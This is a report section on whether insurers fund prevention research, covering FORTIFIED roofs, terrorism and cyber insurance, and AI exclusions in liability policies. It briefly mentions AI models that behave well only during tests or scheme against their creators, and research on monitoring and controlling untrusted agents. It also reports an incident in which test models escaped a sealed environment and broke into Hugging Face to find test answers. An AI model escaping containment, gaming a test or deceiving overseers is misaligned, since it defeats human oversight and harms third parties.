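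By the end of 2025 more than 90,000 homes in 34 states had a certificate, and IBHS had issued over 20,000 of them that year. Alabama led, partly because it required insurers to give discounts. These range from 20% for an older FORTIFIED roof to 50% for a new Gold certificate, but apply only to the wind portion of the premium. Florida already had a similar requirement. Insurers there had to take wind-resistant construction into account in their rates from February 2003, according to *Evolution of Insurance Incentives for Wind-Resistant Construction since Hurricane Andrew*. Insurers had paid for much of the research, but governments still had to push them to reward homeowners for using it.

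### What happened to FORTIFIED roofs in Hurricane Sally

Many insurers doubted that the laboratory results would hold in a real hurricane. Hurricane Sally was the first to hit a large number of FORTIFIED homes. It struck the Alabama coast in September 2020 with sustained winds of 105 miles an hour.

The best field study of the standard is *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025), by Alabama's insurance department and the Center for Risk and Insurance Research. The state ordered insurers to provide policy and claims records for the worst-hit area, and 86 companies responded. After removing mobile homes, policies without wind cover and other poor matches, the researchers had 40,195 policies. They set aside another 7,685 homes that met similar local building codes but had no certificate. The table shows the averages for the rest (the Gold payments are calculated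 from the study's totals).

| Type of house | Policies | Share with a paid claim | Insurers paid per policy | Insurers paid per $1 of premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 25,093 | 26% | $5,522 | $2.59 |
| FORTIFIED Roof | 1,705 | 12% | $2,100 | $1.15 |
| FORTIFIED Gold | 5,712 | 8% | $1,259 | $0.98 |

A house with a FORTIFIED roof cost its insurer 62% less than a conventional one. Laboratory tests and commercial models had predicted savings of 20% to 50%. Even after the discounts, insurers paid much less per dollar of premium on the FORTIFIED houses.

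Simple averages could mislead if the certified houses stood in calmer places. The researchers compared each one with the nearest uncertified house within a quarter of a mile, which would have had similar wind and rain. Falling trees caused 46% of the claims, and a better roof can't do much about them, so the researchers also repeated the analysis without that damage. Across the comparisons, FORTIFIED Roof reduced the number of claims by 55% to 73% and their average size by 14% to 20%. Gold reduced the number by 63% to 74% and the average size by 20% to 40%.

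The study's main weakness is that it left an analysis of roof age for later. The FORTIFIED roofs were fairly new, whereas the conventional group included old ones that would have leaked more in any case. Owners who seek a certificate may also take better care of their homes. IBHS gave the study technical help, and the insurance commissioner openly hoped to publicise good results. But the differences are so large, and persist between such close neighbours, that the standard very likely prevented a good deal of damage. A stronger hurricane might give different results.

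The homes that met similar local codes help separate the effect of certification from that of roof age, because their roofs were also fairly new. They did better than conventional houses, but certified FORTIFIED roofs did more than 50% better than they did. The researchers think the difference came from inspection. A FORTIFIED evaluator has to verify every part of the work, while a local building inspector may arrive after the shingles have covered the nails. If they are right, insurers paid partly for a way to check that builders had followed the research. AI insurers would face a similar problem if a developer claimed to use a safety method that nobody outside the company could check.

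### Who pays for the stronger roofs

The researchers estimated that FORTIFIED roofs on all the conventional houses in the sample would have saved insurers $99.9 million in Sally. This is probably a little high, because they applied reductions that partly exclude damage from falling trees to losses that include it. The simple averages in the table give about $86 million. Either figure is more than four times what IBHS spent in 2023, and covers only one storm in a small part of one state.

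Replacing the roofs would have cost far more than the research. Alabama's grant programme pays up to $10,000 towards a FORTIFIED roof, and the average job costs about $13,000. At that price, new roofs for all 25,093 conventional houses would have cost $326 million. Insurers would have needed three or four storms like Sally to recover the money, and most homeowners could have changed insurers by then. The $326 million somewhat overstates the cost, since some of the houses would have needed a new roof soon anyway.

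Insurers therefore had good reason to pay for the research but not for all the roofs. Newman, IBHS's general counsel, told the Senate that insurers alone shouldn't have to repay homeowners the full cost through lower premiums. In Alabama, fees that the insurance industry pays to the state fund the grants, which had covered about 8,700 roofs by late 2024. Homeowners and builders paid for most of the other certified homes. Besides lower premiums, they get a higher sale price, because buyers pay about 7% more for a FORTIFIED house than for an identical one without the certificate.

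### Why hurricane insurers paid for engineering

Being able to test houses against wind clearly helped hurricane insurers, but engineers can also test buildings against bombs, and governments have done so for decades. Terrorism insurers could have paid for similar work on windows and walls, but real attacks were too rare to show whether the results held outside the laboratory. Even for hurricanes, the research centre had been open for ten years before Hurricane Sally provided a good test.

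A stronger explanation is that terrorists switch targets. Suppose a bank puts barriers around its headquarters and the attackers choose a hotel down the road instead. The bank's insurer saves money if a competitor covers the hotel, but Pool Re, which reinsures most of the market, saves nothing. A large market share normally makes prevention more valuable to an insurer, but it makes prevention less valuable when the attack only moves elsewhere. Hidden devices such as Lojack, a tracker for stolen cars, avoid this problem because thieves can't tell which cars have one.

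Some protection, such as glass that holds together when it breaks, works wherever a bomb goes off. But attackers can also change weapons. In the 2017 attack at London Bridge, they used a van and knives, which better windows would not have stopped. Many nearby businesses whose buildings were undamaged lost income because they were behind police cordons. Strengthening a roof, by contrast, doesn't change where a hurricane strikes or what kind of storm it is.

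The government backstop is a weaker explanation, because hurricane insurers had one too. Florida's Cat Fund had existed for 17 years when the research centre opened, though it covers only Florida, and IBHS's members also pay for hail, wildfire and hurricanes elsewhere. A backstop can also fund prevention. Florida law requires at least $10 million a year of the Cat Fund's investment income to be spent on work that reduces hurricane losses. Florida International University's *Hurricane Loss Reduction for Residences and Mobile Homes in Florida* reports that $700,000 of this goes to the university's hurricane research. A backstop for AI could fund research under a similar rule.

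The losses that insurers keep under a backstop matter more. An industry representative told Claims Journal (2013) that nothing would stop a Category 5 hurricane, but that many claims came from tropical storms and Category 1 hurricanes, where better building could reduce the damage. These losses return every few years, and insurers pay most of them. By contrast, Pool Re's terrorism claims averaged about £20 million a year over three decades. Research that cut those claims by 2% would save £400,000 a year, while a 2% cut in American natural disaster losses would save $520 million in a year with $26 billion of losses. Terrorism insurers mainly fear a rare, enormous attack, and the government would pay for much of that.

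Terrorism is both rarer than storm damage and carried out by people who adapt, so the two cases can't fully separate these explanations. AI risk could resemble either. Ordinary failures, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's database, may become frequent enough to study, and testers can reproduce many of them. A model that behaves well only during tests would be more like a terrorist, since a safeguard against one kind of bad behaviour might lead it to try another. Trout expects AI insurers to face less of this problem than cyber insurers do, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators". That exception includes some of the cases that worry alignment researchers most. Insurers would have the strongest reason to pay for research into ordinary failures, which would reduce the risk of a catastrophe only if ordinary failures and catastrophes shared some causes.

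## Cyber insurers and security research

Like terrorism insurers, cyber insurers face attackers who change their methods, but they have plenty of claims to learn from. American insurers received 56,323 cyber claims in 2025. Even so, cyber insurers' known research spending has gone mostly into pricing and their own customers' defences. Scholars disagree about whether AI insurers would do better.

### From data breaches to ransomware

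In 2002 California became the first American state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Victims could then sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study in which breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal expenses, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers started with breaches because the new laws gave them at least some data. They knew far less about other attacks, which companies kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

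In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, give discounts for them, and update their requirements at each yearly renewal, much faster than a regulator could.

Insurers later extended their cover to ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. Many also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected this, because their records of data theft were little help in predicting losses from a crime that could stop a factory for weeks. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

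Insurers also put lower limits on ransomware cover and began to require specific safeguards, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for international bodies of financial supervisors. These safeguards included multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, and endpoint detection, which is software that monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour.

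Both safeguards had existed for years. Trout and colleagues think insurers might have limited the surge in ransomware if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pushed them to set minimum requirements earlier. While claims were low, an insurer that demanded more than its rivals risked losing customers. Heavy losses made most insurers stricter at about the same time, so customers had fewer lenient insurers to switch to.

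The requirements do seem to have led customers to spend more on security. The Geneva Association (2026), a think tank funded by insurers, cites a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies said they had increased security spending to apply for cover. That figure may be too high, because companies like to describe themselves as diligent, and more spending doesn't always mean fewer attacks.

### Scanning customers and studying claims

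Insurers used to assess customers almost entirely through long questionnaires. A company might answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, forgetting that a few old accounts don't have it. Many insurers now also scan their customers' systems from the internet, much as an attacker would, for problems such as a remote-login service with a known flaw. They can then ask the customer to fix any they find. Mosaic, an insurer that built its own system for this market, continues to monitor customers after the policy starts, according to *A Carrier Built The Thing Vendors Have Been Selling* (Hinton, 2026).

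Some insurers have their own security researchers. Beazley owns a security company that tracks which software flaws attackers are using. At-Bay, which sells security services along with insurance, studied claims from more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one policy in force for one year). Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that in 73% of the 2025 ransomware cases where At-Bay could identify the entry point, up from 38% in 2023, attackers got in through a VPN, which employees use to reach the company network remotely.

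One in three of At-Bay's ransomware claims involved a SonicWall device, though this might only mean that SonicWall is popular with At-Bay's customers. If insurers published the number of claims for each product relative to the number of customers using it, the results would be close to crash ratings for cars.

The best-known studies of safeguards come from Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker. For its 2023 report, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, it matched its records of cyber claims with companies' answers to hundreds of questions about their own security, then calculated how strongly each answer correlated with having an incident. The report covers the 12 types of safeguard that insurers commonly require. Marsh McLennan repeated the analysis in later years.

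| Safeguard | Difference in the chance of an incident | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt patching of serious flaws | About half | 2023 |
| Regular drills for responding to a breach | 13% lower | 2025 |
| Endpoint detection on another 25% of computers | 10% lower | 2025 |
| Multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, compared with other kinds | 9% lower | 2025 |

Only 24% of the companies in the 2023 study patched promptly, the lowest rate for any safeguard, according to StrategicRISK's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective*. Shapefin reports the 2025 result for endpoint detection software. If the reductions in breach risk compounded, a company that extended the software from a quarter of its computers to all of them would be about 27% less likely to have a breach.

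These figures are useful for pricing, but they don't show that the safeguards prevented the incidents. A company that patches quickly probably does many other things well, and the study relies on what companies report about themselves. It is especially doubtful that breach drills prevent incidents, since practising a response shouldn't do much to keep attackers out. Insurers could get better evidence by giving a safeguard free to a random half of their customers and comparing the two groups' claims.

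### Shared claims data through CyberAcuView

For most of cyber insurance's history, each insurer kept its claims data to itself. The data company Verisk tried to set up an exchange, which had six members at one point. Verisk had a good argument for sharing data, because when a 2019 conference compared different firms' models of the same catastrophes, such as a cloud outage, their estimates of the worst likely loss were far apart.

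Seven insurers founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to combine their data: AIG, AXIS, Beazley, Chubb, The Hartford, Liberty Mutual and Travelers (Osental, *Cyber consortium backed by insurers including AIG, Chubb and The Hartford*). CyberAcuView's plans included finding the causes of losses, identifying the most important safeguards, and working with the police against ransomware (Carrier Management, 2021). The founders own all of CyberAcuView, and other insurers can join as associates.

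An insurer has to contribute data to CyberAcuView to receive any. By about 2023 CyberAcuView was collecting data from 40% to 50% of the American cyber insurance market, according to Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*. Car insurers' shared records cover about 85% of the car insurance market.

One of its main products is an index of what large cyber events cost insurers, produced with the Swiss company Perils. Insurance Journal reported that the index covers events that affect several insurers and cost the industry more than $500 million. Investors can use it to decide when a catastrophe bond, which pays insurers after a very large loss, should pay out. The index helps insurers spread the risk of an attack but doesn't make one less likely.

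### Has any insurer paid to make common software safer?

In cyber insurance, the closest counterpart to alignment research would be work on software that many companies use. For example, an insurer could pay engineers to find and fix flaws in a free program that millions of websites use.

Cyber insurance has no well-known equivalent of the car insurers' crash tests. Trout and colleagues list research that insurers have funded for the common good. Their cyber example is catastrophe modelling, while their examples of safety research come from cars and buildings. Insurers may have paid for smaller projects that attracted little attention. Insurers' researchers can also help everyone by reporting flaws to a product's maker.

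In 2014 researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Thirteen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, then promised almost $4 million over three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects. No insurers were among them. The bank JPMorgan Chase later helped found a successor to this effort, so such funding doesn't have to come from the technology industry. Cyber insurance was still small in 2014, which gave insurers less reason to contribute.

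Cyber insurers would have more reason to pay for security research now. American cyber premiums came to about $9.46 billion in 2025, and claims cost insurers 53 cents per dollar of premium, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026), a trade journalist's account of the state regulators' yearly report. Insured losses were therefore about $5 billion. A $4 million project would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by 0.08% for one year. Chubb, the largest American cyber insurer, collected $629 million in premiums. If its claims were typical, the project would have to reduce them by about 1.2% for one year to justify Chubb paying for it alone.

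So a joint project would be cheap for the industry, and insurers can already organise one through CyberAcuView. But insurers pass about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers. If the reinsurer also takes half of the claims, an insurer that prevents a $10 million loss saves only $5 million. Reinsurers therefore have a strong interest in such research too, particularly since each one covers many insurers.

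Another obstacle is that companies often fail to install fixes that already exist. The regulators' report cites Verizon's finding that companies had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a government list of flaws that attackers use, down from 38%. When customers haven't installed an existing fix, an insurer may save more by pressing them to install it than by paying someone to find another flaw.

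### Limits on catastrophes and state-backed attacks

Cyber losses are correlated partly because Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure. Each had a significant outage in 2025. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, considers the most extreme cyber losses too big for private insurers to carry (Hinton 2026, *Swiss Re*).

In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that its insurers had not priced for cyberattacks. Several governments blamed Russia for the attack, and the insurers argued that their war exclusion applied, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. Since NotPetya, property insurers have adopted clauses that exclude many cyber losses, and cyber insurers have rewritten their war exclusions.

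Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover under common rules, made such exclusions compulsory for stand-alone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. Insurers must exclude losses from war, unless another clause already does, and losses from state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or its security. Each policy must also state whether it still covers computers outside the affected country, and how the insurer and customer will decide which state was responsible.

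These rules exclude government attacks that cripple a country, which could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. If state-backed hackers steal one company's designs, its policy may still pay. Many policies also exclude failures of infrastructure such as power grids and undersea cables. A few insurers sell cyber-war cover separately.

Exclusions like these reduce L in the funding condition most for flaws that an enemy state could use against a whole country. Insurers may also spend money on lawyers and investigators to argue about which government was behind an attack, which doesn't prevent attacks.

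Currat and colleagues estimate that insurers pay for about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Safer software would mostly benefit people and companies that make no insurance claims, so even an insurer that acted in its own financial interest would fund far less research than society needs.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against AI insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurers to repeat this record. Their first reason is the lack of data. Most companies have no duty to report AI incidents, and a victim of hacking may never learn that the attacker used AI. Because AI systems change quickly, even good data could soon be out of date.

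They also doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Doing this properly takes experts whom most insurers don't employ, and customers and brokers will favour an insurer that asks fewer questions. Cyber insurers faced the same problems and set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A customer that spent more on security often paid the same premium as before, so it had little financial reason to do so.

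Insurers would also have to decide which safeguards to require. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers never had good evidence about which safeguards work best, and that the problem is worse for AI because experts agree on little beyond general ideas such as audits and testing.

Lawyers make this harder to fix. After an attack, the insurer often supplies the customer with a lawyer to oversee the technical investigation. A written report showing that someone ignored a warning could help the customer's opponents in court, so the lawyer may discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place or sharing what they found. This protects the customer from lawsuits, but the insurer loses the evidence it would need to prevent the next attack. In anesthesia, researchers were able to improve safety by studying old malpractice files because those files recorded what had gone wrong.

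Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require reporting and testing instead of waiting for insurers. Congress did not pass a law to collect reports of serious cyber incidents from critical industries until 2022, 20 years after California's data breach law.

### Trout's reply and the evidence from 2026

Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have started to overcome the problems. Continuous scanning gives them information that customers might leave out of a questionnaire. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. Trout takes this as a sign that some safeguards last even when the technology changes.

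Recent claims data partly support this. Among American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, Chubb received about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, down from 15 a year earlier. Currat and colleagues say better security is the main reason claims have stayed under control. But the average claim from these companies doubled, from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) attributes the increase partly to business interruptions and privacy lawsuits. Multiplying the two figures gives about $44 million in claims per 100 policies, up from $33 million the year before.

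Smaller companies' claims became cheaper at Chubb and at Coalition, another cyber insurer. But At-Bay, which is known for combining insurance with security, reported 7% more claims per customer and a record average cost of $221,000 per claim. Its loss ratio was 73%, well above the industry's 53%. One insurer's results for one year depend a good deal on luck and on the price it charges, but At-Bay's don't suggest that scanning is a complete solution.

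Trout also argues that insurance can help even when premiums don't reflect a company's safeguards. A premium based on the company's size or the scale of its AI deployment still rises as either grows. If an insurer charged $2 per user (an invented figure), a developer that added 10 million users would pay $20 million more, so it would have to consider some of the possible future damage before expanding.

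Premiums only give companies a reason to be careful if they are large enough to matter. Insurers worldwide collected about $15.3 billion for cyber cover in 2024, which was at most about 1.5% of the yearly cost of cyber incidents, since even low estimates put that cost at around $1 trillion. Premiums also don't always follow the risk. American cyber prices fell for eight quarters in a row up to early 2026 as insurers competed for customers, even though insurers' losses were rising. The lower prices gave companies less reason to be careful while attackers were becoming faster.

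AI is part of the reason for that speed. The regulators' report cites an estimate that the average time attackers need to exploit a new flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own in every major operating system and browser. Currat and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025 than in 2024.

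This hasn't yet produced a clear increase in AI claims. WTW's *Getting value from cyber insurance* found that AI was making existing threats such as ransomware worse but was not a separate cause of claims. That is weak evidence of safety, because insurers often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Insurers could easily be back where they were in 2018, with a fairly profitable business and data that is little help in predicting the next few years.

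Some cyber insurers seem to be using questionnaires again as their first response to AI. *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions* (Hinton, 2026) cites a security consultant who said insurers were adding questions about companies' AI guidelines and lists of AI tools. But a company can have an excellent AI policy that its employees ignore. Other cyber insurers have excluded AI or don't mention it in their insurance policies.

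### Which problems would hold back AI safety research

Schwarcz and Wolff mainly ask whether insurance makes customers more careful. Some of their points count less against the idea that insurers might pay for research. An insurer that can't tell safe customers from risky ones can't reward the safe ones with lower premiums. But if it pays for research into a better way of training models, it benefits from every customer that uses the improved models, without having to inspect any of them. Poor information about individual customers could even make such research more attractive to insurers than loss control.

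The shortage of proven safeguards also gives insurers some reason to pay for research, since an insurer that doesn't know what to require could hire people to find out. Cyber insurers did this with studies like Marsh McLennan's, though these compared existing safeguards rather than inventing new ones. Multi-factor authentication was ready to use when insurers needed it. Nobody has an equally reliable way to stop an AI agent from pursuing the wrong goal, so an AI insurer that only spread existing methods would achieve less.

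Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that the lack of incident findings is a more serious problem. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should require a proper technical report before paying a large AI claim. An insurer might hesitate to be the only one requiring this, because the report could make the customer lose in court and increase the amount the insurer has to pay. Laws that require disclosure or settle in advance who is liable would reduce that conflict.

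For several years, big companies with good security have also been moving some or all of their cyber risk from commercial insurers to captives, which are insurers they own, according to an analyst quoted in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*. Commercial insurers then lose premiums and claims data from some of the companies best able to help with research. AI developers could also move their risk to captives.

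Insurers may be most interested in research on detecting and containing failures, rather than preventing them. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) found from the insurer's claims that how quickly a company detected and contained an attack mattered far more than the number of attempts. Resilience also sells security advice, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sensible. For AI, it would favour research on monitoring agents and stopping them before a mistake spreads. This research overlaps with work on controlling AI agents that developers can't trust, one of the few kinds of alignment research that Trout expects insurers to fund.

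Upstream research could reduce claims much faster for AI insurers than for cyber insurers, provided that developers agree to use it. When someone fixes a flaw in ordinary software, thousands of companies may each have to install the fix, and many don't. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all its customers in a day. Companies that download a model and run it themselves would still have to install the new version.

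## AI exclusions in business insurance

Most of the insurers that would have to pay for an AI accident today never decided to cover AI and set a price for it, as cyber insurers did with hacking. Their policies cover injuries, damage or professional mistakes in general, and AI became one more cause of them. Since 2025 many American insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from these policies, which would also remove their reason to pay for safety research.

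### Silent cover for AI

General liability insurance pays when, among other things, a business injures someone, damages their property or defames them in an advertisement. It usually covers any cause that the policy doesn't exclude. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure them, the shop's insurer probably has to pay, even if it didn't know about the chatbot. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that lawyers call this "silent AI" and compares it to the "silent cyber" cover that insurers discovered in their policies 20 years ago.

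Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. Insurers know very little about this exposure. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025, and CSIS reports that most of the answers reflected opinions rather than data, because insurers collect little information about how customers use AI. The Geneva Association (2026) surveyed 600 businesses in six countries and found that more than 60% of the medium-sized and large ones believed their insurance already covered generative AI.

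An insurer can end silent cover by naming AI in the policy and charging for that cover. It can also set a lower limit for AI losses, so that a $10 million policy might pay only $250,000 (an invented figure) for them. Or it can exclude AI losses.

### The standard exclusion forms

Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published six forms that exclude generative AI. Three of them concern general liability, and insurers have been able to add these to policies since January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of the three. CG 40 47 is the broadest and excludes injuries, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48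 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes injuries and property damage from the cover for products and finished work.

Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed one that bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it. The exclusion extends beyond generative AI, and it applies even if the customer is only alleged to have used AI.

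In a hypothetical example, a builder asks a chatbot how thick the beams of a wooden balcony should be and does the rest of the job without AI. The answer is wrong. A year after the builder finishes, the balcony collapses and injures two guests, who settle for $800,000. Without an AI exclusion, the builder's insurer pays the settlement, minus any deductible. If the policy has the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer can refuse to pay because the injuries arose out of generative AI. A small builder might then go bankrupt, and the guests might never get their money.

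The table adds two other claims. An insurer with no AI exclusion would pay all three.

| Claim against the builder | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 | CG 35 08 | Berkley's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The balcony collapses because of the chatbot's answer | Refused | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor | Refused | Refused | Paid | Refused |
| A balcony collapses, and the victim wrongly alleges that the builder used AI | Probably paid | Paid | Probably paid | Refused |

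Contractors are a realistic example. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 38% of contractors said AI had measurably affected their business, up from 17% a year earlier. They used AI most often to estimate costs.

### How many policies exclude AI

Insurers generally have to file a new exclusion with state regulators before they use it. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among those that filed. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, and 2,369 of them were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

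These figures count filings, so they don't measure how many policies exclude AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) refers to policies in its title but relies on the same count. Sixty insurers each filing one form in all 50 places would produce 3,000 records before anyone had sold a policy. A filing in force only means that the insurer may use the exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

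There seems to be no public count of policies that exclude AI, and reports from autumn 2026 give different impressions, though they could all be true. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. In October, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026), brokers were urging clients to check whether they still had cover. In November, Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data for pricing AI risk, said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). As of December 2026, most large insurers can probably exclude AI, but probably only a minority of policies do. Renewals over the next year should show how far insurers mean to go.

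CSIS also illustrates insurers' retreat from AI coverage with a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of insurance, which shows 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The table is poor evidence of a retreat because the broker Aon drew up the original in 2023, two years before the ISO forms, and many of the combinations wouldn't be covered for any technology. For example, insurance against employees' lawsuits doesn't cover patent infringement, whether or not AI was involved.

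### Disputes over the wording

The ISO forms exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. Both parts of that wording are open to dispute. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that lets a whole defective batch through and causes thousands of identical claims. The camera only marks each item as good or bad. The insurer could call that mark a response, while the manufacturer could reply that the camera doesn't generate anything.

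"Arising out of" could also apply to injuries connected to AI only indirectly. Suppose a factory uses AI to investigate an accident, the AI's report misses the cause, and the same machine injures a second worker. The law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells software for such investigations, warn in a paper that an insurer might refuse a claim like this. A court might disagree with the insurer. Merck's insurers tried and failed to use a war exclusion to refuse its claim over a cyberattack, and courts have hardly considered AI exclusions yet.

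Brokers, who arrange insurance for businesses, have objected to broad exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October of "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that AI is often just a new form of an old risk and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Brokers have an interest in opposing exclusions, since they would have to explain refused claims to angry clients, but they could also earn commission on separate AI policies. Studer's argument is a good one, because once most firms use AI for some part of most jobs, an exclusion like CG 40 47 could give the insurer grounds to dispute almost any claim.

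AI agents can also cause losses by doing things nobody told them to do. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment with their safeguards off. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. CSIS notes that cyber policies that define a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover an agent's actions. That same month, before OpenAI disclosed the incident, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents as well. Insurers may stop covering losses from this kind of behaviour, which alignment research aims to prevent, before they have had many claims.

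### Why insurers find AI hard to insure

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | The problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum possible loss (fails) | A worst case it can afford | Bad code or a faulty model can disrupt many businesses |
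| Average loss (fails) | Claims of moderate size | Fines and misinformation can be very expensive |
| Information asymmetry (fails) | To know nearly as much as the customer | It struggles to check the customer's safeguards |
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell if failures are random |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Data are scarce, but there should be enough in a few years |
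| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits that satisfy customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI output is biased or harmful |
| Legality | Clear laws | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

CSIS gives two versions of these results. The first lists loss frequency among the three criteria that fail outright and the other six as under strain. The second replaces loss frequency with average loss, and lists five criteria as under strain and one as satisfied. In its summary, the Geneva Association (2026) singles out maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry, which supports the second version. The difference matters because a shortage of claims would resolve itself as accidents happened.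 The association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion.

The rating for average loss looks the most doubtful. CSIS defends it with a list of losses that runs from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to the $1.5 billion the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. It attributes them all to the same failure, a system confidently producing false content. But Anthropic was sued for copying books, and another loss on the list was a $25 million deepfake fraud. Car insurance would look just as unpredictable if someone listed scratched doors, stolen cars and motorway pile-ups together. Insurers could make AI losses more predictable by separating them into types and pooling their claims.

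They may soon have more claims to pool. Wolfe Research estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, 140% more than the year before. That is still a small number for a country with millions of businesses, and this fits what Doyle said about claims.

Information asymmetry is a more serious problem, and insurers face it with AI models as well as with customers. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, so insurers can't test it. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated public benchmarks left insurers unable to evaluate frontier models. Better tests and audits would help, and insurers have paid for this kind of pricing research before. Only the maximum possible loss gives insurers a strong reason to want safer models.

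### Dependence on three model providers

Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers that all use AI agents. In a normal year, 50 of them have unrelated accidents that cost $100,000 each, or $5 million in total. If the three providers have equal shares, about 2,700 customers rely on each one. A faulty update that caused the same $100,000 loss at one in ten of those customers would cost the insurer $27 million at once, more than five times its losses in a normal year.

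An insurer can't avoid the risk of many losses from one mistake by covering a mixture of hospitals, law firms and shops, because they may all use the same AI model. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

CSIS considers this worse than the equivalent problem in cyber insurance, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to every other company with the same software. But that understates the cyber problem, since hackers can use one flaw against thousands of companies, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages around the world in 2024. AI may well be more concentrated, but cyber insurers have built a large business despite failures that hit many customers at once, partly by excluding the worst of them from coverage.

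### How little cover frontier developers can buy

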